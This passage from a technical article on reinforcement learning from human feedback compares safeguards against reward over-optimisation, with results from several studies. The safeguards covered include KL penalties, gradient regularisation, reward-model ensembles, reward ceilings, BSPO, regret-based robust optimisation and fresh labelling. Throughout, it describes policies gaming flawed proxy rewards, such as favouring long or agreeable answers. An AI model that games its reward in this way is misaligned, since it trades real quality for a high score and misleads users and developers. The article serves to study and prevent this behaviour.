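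| Safeguard | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation performed best at every model size, though the margin was clear only for the largest. When the researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient regularisation had its largest lead when the reward model was weak, while resets did slightly better when the reward model was strongest. GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the final answers, so the win rates cannot be used to detect any bias it has.

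The method also helped with rule-based rewards, where the KL penalty tends to hinder training. On GSM8K, it outperformed training both with the KL penalty and with no penalty. On competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with the method and 54.8% without it. Accuracy on the hardest questions kept rising, to 16.2%, whereas the unregularised run peaked early and then declined.

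The theory is weaker than the results. It relies on the same argument about flat optima as the account of resets and has the same limits. It covers policies that have already reached a flat optimum, and the claim that penalising the gradient leads to one comes from supervised learning. The proof also assumes that the proxy reward changes smoothly from one response to the next. Its guarantee weakens as the changes become more abrupt, but abrupt changes are the kind of error that motivated the method.

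### Ensembles and reward ceilings

Other safeguards change the reward rather than the optimiser. Dai and colleagues compared several of them with the KL penalty in one experiment. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 pairs, then trained proxies of three sizes on those pairs, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned Llama model.

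An ensemble combines several reward models and scores each response conservatively, by taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. This reduces the effect of errors that differ between models. With four models whose errors are independent and normal, the lowest score averages about one standard deviation below the mean, so a response that only one model overrates gains little. It does not remove errors that all the models share. If all four learned from the same data that longer is better, even the lowest score for a long answer is too high. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and Dai and colleagues' ensembles of four also over-optimised.

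An ensemble requires training and running several reward models, and it is somewhat too cautious about good responses on which the models happen to disagree. A variant that needs less compute averages the weights of several reward models into a single model.

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) put a ceiling on the reward. They first run experiments to find the proxy score beyond which true quality declines, then train with a constraint that keeps the score below it. This addresses over-optimisation directly, but finding the ceiling requires something close to a gold reward. The constraint works through a weight that rises whenever the score is too high, and this can make training unstable.

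A ceiling on the proxy reward also doesn't determine how the policy reaches it, so the gold reward can still vary. In the three-response example, the proxy rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4. A policy that gives B 62% of the time and A otherwise has a mean proxy reward of 0.62 and a gold reward of 0.62. A policy that gives C 15.5% of the time and A otherwise has the same mean proxy reward, but its gold reward is −0.155. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the constraint held the proxy reward near the ceiling while the gold reward kept changing.

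### Staying where the reward model has data

Dai and colleagues' own method, BSPO, addresses the errors a reward model makes on text unlike its training data, by training PPO's critic to give unsupported tokens the lowest possible value. To identify these tokens, their reward model keeps its original language-model output beside the new score output, and they train the two together. One predicts which response people prefer, and the other predicts the next token in the preference data. A token counts as supported if the second output gives it a probability above zero. (A neural network never outputs an exact zero, so in practice this requires a small cutoff.)

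A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference, including improvements that the data cover well. BSPO leaves the ranking of supported responses unchanged, and in an idealised setting, training provably improves the policy steadily until it reaches the best supported policy.

In the experiment, most of the other methods over-optimised, and as they did, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply. BSPO kept this number low and achieved the highest gold reward at all three proxy sizes. It adds little memory or computation to PPO, but it needs a critic, which GRPO was designed to avoid.

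BSPO relies fully on the proxy for supported tokens, but the proxy still misjudged about a quarter of the pairs made up of them. If labellers favoured long answers, that bias would remain too, because it is well supported by the data. The reward model may also be unreliable on prompts unlike those in the preference data. Finally, the gold reward came from another model, whose scores are more consistent than people's preferences.

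### Robust rewards

A developer can also assume that the reward is wrong by some limited amount and prepare for the worst case. The standard method, distributionally robust optimisation, maximises the lowest reward the policy could earn under any plausible set of rewards. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They instead minimise regret, the gap in reward between the policy and the best policy for whichever rewards turn out to be true.

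For one prompt, suppose that the errors in all the rewards together add up to at most δ. Regret is largest when the whole error falls on one response k, whose true reward is then r_k + δ. The best policy would always give k, while the actual policy gives it with probability π_k. The worst-case regret is therefore

max_k [r_k + δ − δ·π_k] − Σ_j π_j·r_j.

To reduce it, training raises the probability of the response with the largest r_k − δ·π_k. This correction gives a reward bonus to high-scoring responses that the policy rarely produces, so it is closer to an exploration bonus than to a penalty. The practical algorithm estimates the maximum from sampled responses and adds the bonus to GRPO.

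In the paper's experiment, the method's gold reward peaked at 1.43. PPO reached 1.20 and GRPO 1.27, while standard robust optimisation got no higher than 0.79. The method has no KL penalty, but its best version uses the KL divergence from the reference model to adjust δ during training, so that version still needs a reference model.

It addresses the danger of committing to one response because of a small and possibly mistaken lead, but not the danger of a large error on a rare response. In the three-response example with δ = 10, the exact optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.17, 0.27 and 0.57, for a gold reward of −0.30. That is more sensible than standard robust optimisation, which ignores the proxy's ranking and gives all three the same probability, but neither method accounts for C being rare to begin with. A real run starts from the reference and never reaches the exact optimum,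 which may be why the experiment turned out better than the example.

### Fresh labels

None of these methods corrects the reward model, but new labels on the current policy's outputs do. These labels concentrate on whatever the policy is starting to exploit. In the three-response example, a sample of 1,000 responses includes about 10 copies of the overrated response C when drawn from the reference, about 60 after training at β = 2, and about 270 after training at β = 1. Once the reward model scores C correctly, further optimisation moves probability to B.

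Developers must collect new labels as the policy changes, and Ackermann and colleagues say people use a KL penalty instead because this is expensive. Labels from a model are cheaper. For their instruction-tuned set-ups, Meng and colleagues drew five responses per prompt from the starting model and had a small preference model choose the best and worst. Replacing the small model with a stronger reward model improved the results significantly, so the quality of the labels matters as well as how recent they are.

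Fresh labels also reflect the labeller's biases. In 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up ratings from ChatGPT users to its reward, and these ratings still favoured agreeable answers. Between rounds of labelling, the policy can exploit errors that the last round missed.

### Is the KL penalty a last resort?

On this evidence, a developer might treat the KL penalty as a last resort. It limits the damage from a bad reward without improving the reward, and it penalises good changes as much as bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it did no better than stopping training early. Gradient regularisation and BSPO each outperformed it in tests by the researchers who proposed them.

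The AlpacaFarm results suggest that the penalty does more than substitute for stopping early. Every run stopped early, and the penalty still raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate by 8.6 points. On TL;DR, it kept training stable at a learning rate where the entropy bonus failed at every model size. The penalty also works well with other safeguards. With Coste and colleagues' ensembles, a small penalty was enough to eliminate over-optimisation. It also complements fresh labels, because a policy that changes slowly can exploit an error less before the next round of labelling.

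The alternatives also require the developer to know more. Setting a reward ceiling requires a measurement of true quality, BSPO requires the reward model's training data, and an ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. The KL penalty requires only a copy of the starting model and a value for β. But when a reliable checker supplies the reward, the penalty is often not worth using, as with the smaller GSM8K model.

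The methods also have different effects when set too strong. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference, a working model the developer has already tested. As the entropy bonus κ or the error allowance δ grows, the exact optimum instead approaches a uniform distribution over all token strings, so its output becomes gibberish.
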